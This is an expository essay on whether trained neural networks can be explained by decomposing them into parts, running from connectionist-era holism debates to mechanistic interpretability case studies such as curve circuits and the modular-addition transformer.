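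Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if human memory works like Network A, then beliefs as people ordinarily think of them do not exist, any more than phlogiston does. They do not argue that memory works this way, and they expect some readers to treat the result as a reason to reject connectionism. They also limit the argument to networks that store information in a widely distributed way, whose hidden units cannot easily be interpreted as symbols, and which are meant as theories of psychology rather than of the machinery underlying it. A strong holist would have to prove the first two conditions, which Ramsey and colleagues assume.

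Critics suggested that the network might store each proposition separately in some hidden way. A word processor can scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the system can still erase just that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out such storage in the network and that finding it would seriously undermine their argument, but they think the critics must show that it is likely. The two-weight memory was such a case, but its patterns did not overlap and it had no hidden units, so the same may not be true of Network A.

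Other critics proposed identifying the belief that dogs have fur with the pattern of hidden activations the proposition produces, which in Network A is (21, 75, 73, 12). Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last, whereas a network has only one such pattern at a time. Most readers, for example, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it. A disposition to produce the pattern would last, but they see no way for one such disposition to be active while another is idle, because the same weights underlie both.

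We can use the input codes to test how far all this supports strong holism. The table gives the answers in the training set, with a dash where the set contained no such proposition.

| Property | Code | Number of ones | Dogs | Cats | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fleas | 00111111 | 6 | true | true | false |
| fur | 00001111 | 4 | true | true | – |
| paws | 00110011 | 4 | true | true | – |
| legs | 00111100 | 4 | true | – | false |
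| scales | 00110000 | 2 | false | – | true |
| fins | 00001100 | 2 | false | false | true |
| gills | 00000011 | 2 | – | false | true |

All 16 answers follow a single rule. A dog or cat has the property if its code contains at least four ones, and a fish has it if its code contains fewer. Two hidden threshold units are enough to apply the rule. Let *n* be the number of ones in the property code, and let *f* be 1 for a fish and 0 otherwise, which the third input unit already indicates. One hidden unit comes on when *n* − 10*f* exceeds 3.5, which happens only for a dog or cat with at least four ones. The other comes on when 10*f* − *n* exceeds 6.5, which happens only for a fish with fewer than four. The output is "true" if either unit is on.

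This hand-built network also gets both of the new propositions about cats right, and it accepts "fish have eggs", whose code contains three ones, without any change to its weights. So Ramsey and colleagues are right that a network can give all these answers without any part that stores "dogs have fur", and it would be pointless to search this one for the part that stores the fact about eggs. Yet the role of each hidden unit can be described in a phrase, so a network can have parts with distinct roles even if it has no part for each proposition. The right answers alone do not show whether Network A learned this rule or something messier. Someone would have to examine its four hidden units to find out.

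The philosopher Frances Egan resists the conclusion about beliefs for a different reason. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, she points out that quantum physics doesn't confirm the everyday picture of solid objects, but it doesn't follow that there are no tables or chairs.

### Skills without a theory

In 1988 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, gave a broader motivation for holism in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. They contrasted neural networks with symbolic AI, the programme of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who also wrote about the watchmakers. Newell and Simon held that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols according to rules. The Dreyfuses traced this idea to Descartes and to Leibniz, who hoped for "a kind of alphabet of human thoughts", a set of simple elements from which every concept could be built.

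Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought that symbolic AI failed on common sense. Researchers could not write down the facts and rules behind even a child's grasp of how liquids behave, and people needed more common sense to apply the rules they did write down. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought that Ludwig Wittgenstein had seen why. He came to believe that it makes no sense to speak of a chair's simple parts in absolute terms, because what counts as a part depends on the purpose of the person dividing it up. Everyday skill may likewise have no context-free elements. A network can acquire such a skill from examples, without anyone supplying a theory of the domain. Language models now answer everyday questions that symbolic AI never could, which supports this part of their view.

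Dreyfus and Dreyfus discuss a network that Hinton trained on family relationships. Some of its hidden units roughly matched features that people would use, such as generation or nationality, but most did not. From some starting weights, the network learned the relationships with no obvious use of those features. This doesn't show that the network itself has no parts.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus concede that, in a layered network of on-off units, one can always describe a hidden unit as a detector of whichever input patterns turn it on. They call these sets of patterns "highly abstract features", and most would have no name in any human language. They think such features cannot support a theory of the domain, because teaching the network one more association would change what some of the units detect.

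A part can have a definite role even if more training will change it. The bigger difficulty is that a description of that role may be useless. Sixteen on-off inputs can form 65,536 patterns, and a list of the 20,000 that activate some unit would hardly count as an explanation. But a long list can sometimes be described briefly, as "a fish with a short code" does for many patterns. Whether such a description exists can differ from one unit to the next.

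Dreyfus and Dreyfus say that neural network modelling is not committed to hidden units being either interpretable or uninterpretable. Their strongest holistic claim is about people, who they suspect are "much more holistic than neural nets" because human intelligence depends on a body, its needs and a whole culture.

### The steam engine's governor

Strong holism also needs an account of what an explanation without parts would look like. The philosopher Tim van Gelder offered one in *Connectionism and Dynamical Explanation* (1991). According to him, connectionists often explain a network by treating its state as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The point moves as the activations change, and the explanation describes the paths it can take. Some networks, for instance, pass activity around until they settle into a stable pattern. To explain why a network settled into a particular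 pattern, a researcher says that it started in that pattern's basin of attraction, the region from which every path leads to the pattern. Van Gelder also uses Elman's paths through sentences as an example.

A mechanic explains a car engine by describing the carburettor, the cylinders and how they work together. A dynamical account would instead track quantities such as temperature, pressure and revolutions per minute, which, as van Gelder says, can't be taken out of the engine the way a carburettor can. He thinks the mechanic's style of explanation is little help with networks, because their "parts" are so numerous and so alike. He allows that someone who wants to know why the system follows the paths it does may need a further explanation, presumably in terms of its parts, but he claims that the dynamical explanation is useful without it.

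In a 1995 paper van Gelder went further, drawing on the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed steady. The engine's flywheel turns a spindle with two hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage starts to close the steam valve, and when it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder compared this with an imaginary computer-controlled governor that would measure the speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction and adjust the valve, one step after another. A separate component could do each step. In Watt's governor the speed affects the arms while the arms affect the speed, and van Gelder denied that it divides into components in this way. He suggested that minds might be more like Watt's governor.

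Bechtel replies that Watt's governor does have parts with different jobs. The valve controls the steam, the steam drives the flywheel, and the device needs arms to turn the flywheel's speed into an angle that a linkage can use. Bechtel agrees with van Gelder that these jobs do not match the steps of the computer-controlled version. No part of Watt's device, for example, compares the speed with the target. Bechtel concludes that researchers studying brains or engines should learn the operations from the system and not impose a list worked out in advance.

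A simplified governor shows how the parts of a loop can be studied separately. Suppose the speed of the engine, in revolutions per minute, is 200 − 2*A* − *L*, where *A* is the angle of the arms in degrees and *L* is the load, and that the angle is always half the speed. With no load, the engine runs at 100 with the arms at 50 degrees. With a load of 20, it settles at 90 with the arms at 45 degrees. Neither rule by itself gives 90. But an engineer can clamp the arms at 50 degrees, add the same load, and watch the speed fall to 80, which shows how the engine behaves without correction. She can also turn the spindle by hand and see how the arms respond. Combining the two rules she finds this way gives 90.

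Van Gelder's argument therefore supports a second way of explaining networks, which may often be more convenient, but it gives little reason to think the first is impossible.

### Causes that run in both directions

The psychologist Guy Van Orden and his co-author Paap made a similar point against brain research in *Functional Neuroimages Fail to Discover Pieces of Mind* (1997). They criticise the subtraction method, in which researchers scan people during two tasks that supposedly differ by one mental operation and attribute that operation to whichever brain areas differ between the scans. They call this method circular because it works only if the mind consists of separate components that pass their results forward without feedback, and researchers need a correct theory of those components to choose the tasks in the first place.

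Van Orden and other colleagues made a related criticism of double dissociations, pairs of cases in which damage impairs one ability but spares another in the first case, and does the reverse in the second. They contrasted the search for a single cause of each ability with "reciprocal causality", in which everything in the system acts on everything else. They took the brain's dense two-way wiring as a sign that the cognitive system works as a whole. Bechtel, discussing their manuscript, calls their position extremely holistic, and it is about as close as anyone in the debate comes to asserting strong holism.

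Bechtel objects that they considered only the extremes of fully isolated pathways and total interaction. The systems he calls integrated, such as the macaque's visual areas, lie in between. He adds that backward connections in the cortex start and end in different layers from forward connections. This suggests that these backward connections have their own function and do not simply blend everything together.

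Bechtel also cites an artificial network that Jacobs, Jordan and Barto described in 1991, which contained three smaller networks and a gating network that determined which of the three responded to each input. The task was to report either which letter appeared or where it appeared. During training, a network without hidden units came to perform the location task and one with hidden units came to perform the identity task, although nobody had assigned these jobs. This is good evidence that learning can divide up a task, but weaker evidence against Van Orden, because the designers had supplied the separate networks, and a single network without them might not have developed such divisions.

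The charge of circularity seems right as far as it goes, since a method that assumes components cannot prove that they exist or that they don't. The argument from loops applies less directly to many artificial networks than to brains. In NETtalk, signals travel only from input to output. In a transformer, the calculation for one word fragment runs only upward through the layers, and the loop closes only when the model takes the text it has just produced as input. Researchers can also hold any activation in an artificial network at any value, as the engineer did with the governor's arms.

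The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa defends a more recent version in *Emergence in the brain, Part II*, a post based on his book *The Entangled Brain* (2022). He asks readers to suppose that two or more brain regions carry out a function together and that none of them performs a well-defined part of it. His main example comes from monkeys that have to remember something briefly before moving their eyes. During the delay, activity persists in one frontal and one parietal area of the cortex. Hart and Huk (2020) found the two areas so tightly linked on individual trials that they proposed treating them as a "single functional unit". Pessoa expects that in many cases there will be "no catalog of functional atoms" from which to assemble mental abilities.

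To show that the idea isn't esoteric, Pessoa points to artificial networks, in which training shapes many undifferentiated units jointly. But units that are alike before training can differ afterwards. The handbook's exclusive-or network ended up with an OR unit and an AND unit. Pessoa himself raises the serious objection that persistent activity may turn out to consist of simpler operations that single regions do perform. Two units that each pass on whatever they receive can keep a signal going between them, although neither could hold it alone. The pair's memory would then consist of relaying done by each unit. Pessoa predicts that reductions of this kind will fare poorly in the long run.

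Silberstein and Chemero hold that decomposition and localization both fail for some explanations in systems neuroscience. They are arguing against the philosophical view that explanation in biology is always mechanistic, and in a follow-up chapter they pose a dilemma for its defenders. If a mechanistic explanation must decompose a system and localize its operations, then many complex biological systems do not have one. If it doesn't have to, then it is hard to say how a mechanistic explanation differs from any other causal or dynamical one.

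The second half of the dilemma is a fair challenge to Bechtel. If he can describe any system as "integrated", however much its parts interact, then no discovery could count against the analytic-synthetic method. Its defenders need to say in advance what would count as failure. One reasonable test is whether a description of a part's role predicts what the part will do on new inputs. Another is whether the description is shorter than a list of everything the part has done so far.

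### Terabytes, paragraphs and edge cases

For language models, the argument has come to depend more on the network's size. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott give the best-known recent version in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They describe AI models as complex systems, in which many weak, nonlinear connections among huge numbers of components produce properties that a few components would not have. Scientists rarely study such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists try to explain a decision neuron by neuron.

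People often cannot explain their own choices. A driver may be unable to say why she chose one parking space over the one next to it, because many small influences tipped the balance. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect a network's choices to be easier to explain. They say it is merely an assumption that its reasoning follows steps a person could grasp.

Their central argument is about compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone could keep in mind would take up perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. They suggest that if so short a description captured what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. They quote a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton made the same point about recognising pedestrians in images. He said that if there were simple rules for it,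 programmers would have solved the problem ages ago.

A researcher can always shorten a description by keeping the main patterns and dropping the rest. But Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity exists to deal with unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and those are often the cases in which it does something dangerous. An explanation that is right for 99.9% of requests still fails on 1,000 in every million. Anyone who hopes to certify a model as safe by understanding it has to deal with the fact that short explanations are weakest in these unusual cases.

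Hendrycks and Hiscott also survey a separate kind of evidence, the field's past disappointments. They recommend working from the top down instead, for instance through representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons. They report using it to strengthen or suppress particular characteristics of a model, such as honesty. People who think this possible are not strong holists, because they believe that a network contains meaningful things that researchers can change selectively. But they doubt that neurons and circuits are the right place to look for them.

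### The argument step by step

Nobody discussed here states the whole case for strong holism, but their arguments combine into one:

1. Each component of a trained network interacts with very many others and takes part in most of what the network does.
2. A component that interacts so widely has no role that anyone can state separately from the rest.
3. So the network has no parts from which to rebuild its behaviour.
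4. Even if it had, the full account would be too long for anyone to grasp.
5. Any account short enough to grasp would leave out cases that matter.
6. So only a description of the whole can explain what the network does.

Ramsey and colleagues support the first premise and a version of the second that is limited to propositions. Van Orden and Pessoa come closest to supporting the full second premise. Hendrycks and Hiscott mostly provide the fourth and fifth.

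The first premise is plausible for many networks, but the wiring alone doesn't establish it, so how widely a component takes part has to be measured. A connection with a weight near zero does almost nothing, and a unit with an activation of zero sends nothing onwards. In NETtalk, only about a fifth of the hidden units were highly active at a time.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is false as stated. If an output is the weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, every input affects it, so the interaction could hardly be denser. Yet each input contributes a fixed amount whatever the others do, so 1,000 short statements describe the computation completely. The description can grow much longer when the effect of one input depends on others. There may be 499,500 pairs to describe if it depends on one other input at a time, and about 166 million triples if it depends on two. A holist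 should therefore worry less about how many connections a network has than about how many things have to combine before any of them has a definite effect.

A network can be made of simple parts even in the extreme case where the effect of each input depends on all the others. Suppose a network has to determine whether an odd number of its 1,000 inputs are on. Switching any input always changes the answer, but whether it changes from "odd" to "even" or back depends on the other 999. A chain of 999 small exclusive-or networks can still solve the task. The first combines inputs one and two, the second combines that result with input three, and so on, with each network performing the same simple operation.

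The second premise would be true of a network whose internal components behave like the inputs in this example, however the network is divided. Such networks may well exist. But the third step holds only if all trained networks, or at least the interesting ones, are like this, and no argument above shows that they are. Even if single weights have no separate roles, groups of units or directions in activation space might, and a failed search for one part per proposition doesn't rule out other kinds of parts.

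The fourth premise is true if an explanation has to fit in one person's head all at once, but people do not usually ask for that. No engineer can hold the complete design of an airliner in mind, but repairing the landing gear requires only a detailed account of the gear and a summary of what it connects to. An explanation of a network can likewise be very long if each part is short. It may also be much shorter than the weights, because a large part of what a model stores is probably content rather than method, just as a dictionary contains many words but the procedure for looking one up can be described in a sentence.

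However, an explanation can be split into short pieces only if each part can be understood with just a summary of the parts around it, which is Simon's near-decomposability again. Dividing the aircraft manual into chapters would not help if understanding the landing gear required every detail of the engines, the wings and the seats. A model's size therefore rules out explanation by parts only if the parts are too entangled to summarise, as the second premise was supposed to show.

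Hendrycks and Hiscott's fifth argument is stronger. A one-paragraph account of a language model will certainly miss rare cases. A long account in pieces could include them, but someone would have to find them first, and ruling out every dangerous behaviour would mean going through all the pieces, including the dull ones. This is a strong reason not to rely on interpretability alone. It does little to support describing the network as a whole instead, because such descriptions also leave out rare cases, and often more of them.

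The conclusion therefore does not follow, and the comparison with the weather counts against it. A meteorologist who ignores molecules still divides the atmosphere into air masses, fronts and areas of low pressure, and explains a storm by how they interact.

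## The case for taking networks apart and rebuilding them

Even if the argument for strong holism fails, it may still be impossible to explain a network by its parts. Defenders of the analytic-synthetic method need a concept of a part that still applies when parts interact heavily, and at least one example of a trained network that someone has taken apart and rebuilt.

### Parts whose jobs change with the context

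Ylikoski's mature version of localization still required each component to make sense in isolation. Burnston's *Getting over Atomism* proposes dropping that requirement. Burnston defines atomism as the view that one can state a part's function with little reference to the rest of the system, and that explanations run only from the parts to the whole. Together these imply that each part has more or less one fixed function. Under his weaker alternative, contextualism, a system is decomposable if one can say what each part is doing in a given context, and if different parts change their functions in different ways as the context changes.

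His first example is MT, the area of the visual cortex that textbooks describe as representing movement. About 94 percent of its cells also respond selectively to depth. These responses predict how far away an animal will judge something to be, and experimenters can change that judgement by stimulating the area. Atomism would still fail if MT were split into a movement part and a depth part, because the same cells respond to both. But one can still say what MT does. It represents depth whether or not the object is moving, and its range of functions differs from that of V4, an area better known for colour and shape.

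Holists such as Silberstein and Chemero point to parts whose functions depend on context, constant interaction, or the layout of the whole network. Burnston agrees that brains are full of such parts and that they refute atomism, but he denies that they refute decomposition. His main evidence is multiplexing, the use of one channel for several signals, as when radio stations broadcast through the same air at different frequencies. In the brain, signals can be distinguished by their timing relative to a rhythm in the summed electrical activity of thousands of cells. A cell might fire equally often for light and for dark, but at the peak of the rhythm for one and at the trough for the other. Someone who only counted the spikes would wrongly conclude that the cell responded identically to both.

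In one study that Burnston describes, Canolty and colleagues (2012) recorded the same cells in monkeys' motor cortex during two tasks, reaching for a target and moving a computer cursor by controlling the electrical activity at an electrode in the brain. The cells' firing was related to the background rhythm differently in the two tasks, and each pattern came back when the monkeys repeated the corresponding task.

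A second case involves a whole network of brain regions. People drove a virtual passenger from shop to shop, then answered questions about which shops were close together or which they had visited first. The same three regions synchronised their rhythms for both kinds of question, but at 1 to 4 cycles per second for distance and 7 to 10 for order. The researchers used measures of the network's overall connectivity to propose a role for one region. They suggested that the medial temporal lobe, which was the best connected in both tasks, coordinates the rhythm for the others. This is a challenge to the philosopher Charles Rathkopf, who had argued that decomposition no longer applies when an explanation relies on global patterns like these.

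Burnston acknowledges that most of these studies are correlational. They show that the timing of the cells varies with the task, but not that the timing has a causal role. However, he cites another experiment in which interrupting the synchrony between two regions impaired memory in rats. He claims only that complexity does not rule out decomposition, not that every system can be decomposed.

Contextualism might make decomposition too easy, since researchers can add another context whenever a part does something new. Burnston replies that a useful description separates the changes of context that alter a part's function from those that don't, and so lets researchers predict what the part will do in untested cases.

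### Analysis for the holist's own purpose

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook say they think the way to understand AI systems holistically is to take them apart. By "holistic" understanding they mean an account of how a system's organisation produces its behaviour. People who want this kind of understanding are often suspicious of taking things apart, but Kästner and Crook cite Burnston for the point that it need not conflict with reductionist methods.

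Kästner and Crook mainly criticise the standard tools of explainable AI, most of which explain one decision at a time. LIME, a popular one, fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour around a particular input to show which features of that input mattered most. Kästner and Crook accept that such tools are useful, but argue that no number of these explanations is enough to understand how the system works or how it will behave in new situations.

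Supporters' best example is CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers had not predicted this from ordinary reliability tests. A tool that highlighted the label would have shown which part of the image caused the mistake, but not why the label outweighed the apple. Researchers who looked inside the network found neurons that responded to both pictures and written words, which explained the mistake and made similar ones predictable.

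Kästner and Crook therefore recommend the strategy that Bechtel and Richardson found in the life sciences. It starts with decomposition and localization and ends with recomposition, in which researchers rebuild the system from what they have learned. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, makes a similar proposal but calls recomposition optional. The analytic-synthetic method can hardly do without recomposition, because that step shows whether the analysis left anything out. Helmholtz, for example, saw no problem with his account of the ear until he tried to rebuild the ear from it.

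Their argument gives holists a reason to want analysis to succeed, but doesn't show that it will. They do point out that researchers have a much better chance with an artificial network than with a brain, since they know every weight and can make any intervention exactly. On size, they reply that nobody has to study GPT-3's 175 billion parameters one at a time, because the same patterns recur many times within a network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that a mechanistic explanation can stop at any level, just as a biologist can explain an organ without describing its molecules. They use this to reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge that the field is reductionist.

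### From curve detectors to a research programme

Kästner and Crook take their proof of principle from a project that began at OpenAI. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if researchers spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and weights, much as early biologists had studied cells under a microscope. They claimed that the basic units of a network are features, which correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations and sometimes to single neurons; that weights connect features into circuits that people can understand; and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called these claims speculative and compared them to the three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann's third claim, that cells form rather like crystals, turned out to be badly wrong.

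Olah and colleagues' main example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each neuron seemed to detect curves at a particular angle, and together they covered every angle. To test this, the researchers generated the images that activated each neuron most, and these contained curves. They also looked at the photographs that activated it, tested it on artificial curves, and rotated the images until it stopped responding and the next neuron in the family responded instead. They then examined the incoming weights, which combined lines and simpler curves into a curve, and checked that later neurons used the result to detect shapes such as circles and spirals.

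Finally, in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the circuit by setting the weights of a new network by hand, following their understanding of the original. The artificial neurons responded to curves of many sizes and angles in approximately the same way as the trained ones. The original circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but they say its algorithm can be described in a few English sentences. This is a small counterexample to the idea that a short description can't capture what many weights do. However, Olah and colleagues noted many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand. The circuit also lies within the first five layers of one vision model, so understanding it falls far short of the whole-system understanding that Kästner and Crook want.

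Other neurons were harder to interpret. One in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, but not because they have anything in common. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and saw them as a major challenge. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 connections between meanings, and nobody can study these separately.

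By 2025 the field had a more settled procedure and more doubts about how to divide a network into parts. Sharkey and colleagues describe the procedure as a cycle of decomposition, hypothesis and testing. In their view, a good description of a component covers both what activates it and what its activity causes. They define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

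Several findings cast doubt on whether neurons, heads and layers are the right parts. Neurons and attention heads are often polysemantic. Some representations in language models seem to spread over several layers, while editing experiments suggest that a single layer is too coarse a unit. A holist might fairly complain that researchers who can always try another decomposition never have to admit defeat. The best answer is a case in which researchers found the right parts, which were not the obvious ones, and those parts then passed strict tests.

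### A network that adds by turning a dial

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons, trained on modular addition. This works like adding hours on a clock, where eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock, because 7 + 8 = 15 and the count starts again after 12. The clock in the experiment had 113 hours. The network received two numbers *a* and *b* and had to score each of the 113 possible answers *c*, ranking the correct one highest. It trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

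A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The trained network uses a different method, which is easier to follow on a clock with 12 hours.

The network first turns each number into a position on a circle. On the 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes an angle of 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240. The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine. For 7 these are −0.87 and −0.5, and for 8 they are −0.5 and −0.87. As the input increases from 0, the cosine and sine rise and fall in waves.

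The network then has to find the cosine and sine of the combined angle. Two identities from school trigonometry do this by multiplying the waves:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Here *w* is the angle for one hour. For 7 and 8 the first line gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90 degrees, which is 3 hours. The waves repeat every full turn, so the network never has to subtract 12.

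Last, it compares this angle with every possible answer. The score for *c* is

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here only when *c* is the right answer. But near misses score almost as high. On the 12-hour clock, 2 and 4 each score 0.87 when the correct answer is 3. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this as the reason the network needs several circles that turn at different speeds. The table shows the scores for 7 + 8 with three speeds: 30, 90 and 150 degrees per hour.

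| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° an hour | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 | −0.87 | −0.5 |
| 90° an hour | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 150° an hour | 0 | 0.5 | −0.87 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

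All three waves peak at 3, the correct answer, where they add up to 3. They cancel at every other number except 9, on the opposite side of the dial, where they all reach their lowest point. The real network uses five waves, which make 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 full turns as a number goes from 0 to 113.

This network is a good example of weak holism that still allows a complete analysis. The wave at 90 degrees an hour can't pick out the answer without the others, because it peaks equally at 3, 7 and 11. But its contribution to the total doesn't depend on the other waves, and one line of the table gives it in full. Parts interact in the step where the network multiplies waves, but only two quantities combine at a time.

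### How Nanda and colleagues tested the parts

Nanda and colleagues discovered the waves by noticing that activity nearly everywhere in the network rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased. This pattern was suggestive but might have been a by-product of something else, so they then examined the weights. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five waves, account for almost all of the weights that turn the 512 neurons into scores. The remainder was less than 0.55 percent of the size of the weights. The predicted wave in *a* + *b* also explained more than 90 percent of the variation in activity along each direction.

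They found that 433 of the neurons, or 85 percent, each responded mainly to a single wave. Neurons that shared a wave affected the scores only through that wave. If one sorts the neurons by wave, this part of the network looks much like Simon's table with its blocks along the diagonal, although training began with no blocks. The blocks don't correspond to anything in the architecture, and someone who studied the neurons in the program's order would not have seen them.

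The stricter tests changed the network and measured its loss to see whether it still worked. Loss is close to zero when the network assigns nearly all the probability to the right answer, and about 4.7 when it assigns equal probability to each of 113 answers.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activity with formulas in one wave each | 0.00000025 |
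| Keep only the neurons' activity along the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five waves in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Nanda and colleagues replaced most of the neurons with formulas. This made almost no difference, and the network still added correctly. Without the ten directions, the rest of the network did worse than guessing. Replacing the neurons counts as synthesis because the network worked with the researchers' description in place of the original parts.

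In two of these tests the loss fell, so the simplified network was slightly better than the original. This supports the claim that the waves account for the network's performance, but it also means that the description isn't perfectly faithful, because it omits some residue that slightly worsens the original's performance. At losses this small the residue hardly matters for addition, but in a network where rare mistakes are dangerous, it might be the part we'd most want to know about.

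The analysis also explained grokking, a delayed jump in a network's accuracy on examples it was not trained on. This network memorised its training examples early on but did badly on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it suddenly began to get them right. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which waves to look for, they could measure how much the network depended on them by removing them from its scores at each stage of training. The network began to rely on these waves after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before its accuracy on new pairs changed, so tracking accuracy alone would have missed this. The jump came later, as training removed what was left of the memorised answers.

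### What later work revised

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm. Later researchers agreed that the network uses waves but disagreed about the middle step, in which it combines the wave for *a* with the wave for *b*.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, recount how the dispute began. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues had reported that some networks average the two positions on the dial instead of adding the angles. Averaging requires no multiplication. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 7 and 8 lies in the direction of half past seven, and the point halfway between 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, at half past one. Both pairs add up to 3 on this clock, and the halfway point of every other pair that adds up to 3 lies on the same line.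 Each answer has its own line, so later steps can find the answer by working out which line the point is on. Zhong and colleagues called this method the pizza, because the lines divide the dial into slices, and called the original method the clock.

If two networks could learn the same task in unrelated ways, researchers might have to start again with every new network. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the difference between "clock" and "pizza" networks was mostly an illusion. They grouped the neurons by wave and studied each group together, including in one network of each kind that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both networks, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the same filled disc of halfway points. They found this similarity across hundreds of trained networks and concluded that the pure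 clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

Nanda and colleagues had strongly confirmed which waves the network used and what it did with them at the end, but they had not settled how it combined them, because more than one mechanism could have passed their tests. They had also confirmed their account mostly by looking at neurons' outputs, after the activation rule was applied, whereas the later work looked at the inputs.

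McCracken and colleagues proposed a more general description that covers both methods. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about recovering a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The wave at 90 degrees an hour gives this kind of information, since 3, 7 and 11 are the numbers on the dial that leave 3 when divided by 4. Most waves are less precise and favour a range of nearby positions on their own dials, and the network combines the information from them. McCracken and colleagues also proved that the number of waves needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock, and their trained networks followed this pattern.

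Not every extension has held up. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalised the rotation account to other operations, such as combining two ways of reordering a list. McCracken and colleagues report that a later group examined networks trained on that task under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. Analysis and testing can therefore lead researchers to reject an explanation, which partly answers the complaint that analysts never have to admit defeat.

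A network that looks hopelessly mixed in one set of coordinates may have simple parts in another. Researchers who looked for waves in transformers trained on modular multiplication had reported that the networks used every frequency, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) looks for waves over exponents instead. If the size of the clock is a prime number, every number on it except 0 is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two of them becomes the addition problem again, applied to their exponents. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Failing to find simple parts is therefore weak evidence that a network has none, unless the search was thorough.

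### Whether addition is too easy

The obvious objection is that modular addition is nothing like the work of a language model. Nanda and colleagues say that their network solves one simple task with a single circuit, that the analysis took a great deal of manual effort, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. A critic could add that mathematicians have understood addition on a circle for centuries, so researchers knew what the network had to compute and already had the right tools. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), another study of arithmetic in a transformer, notes that one can write down the possible algorithms for arithmetic in advance, but that people can rarely specify tasks in language and vision precisely enough to do the same.

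This is partly overstated, because Nanda and colleagues knew the right answers but not how the network computed them. Sharkey and colleagues cite the network as a case in which a transformer found a strategy that people would not have used and that researchers understood only in retrospect. So researchers can use the analytic-synthetic method to discover a mechanism that nobody had thought to look for.

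Some evidence also suggests that such mechanisms can be parts of larger ones. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer that has to look up the values of variables and then add them. Its attention heads find the values and pass them to a later layer, which does the modular addition. The addition mechanism keeps its function within the larger one, as the analytic-synthetic method requires.

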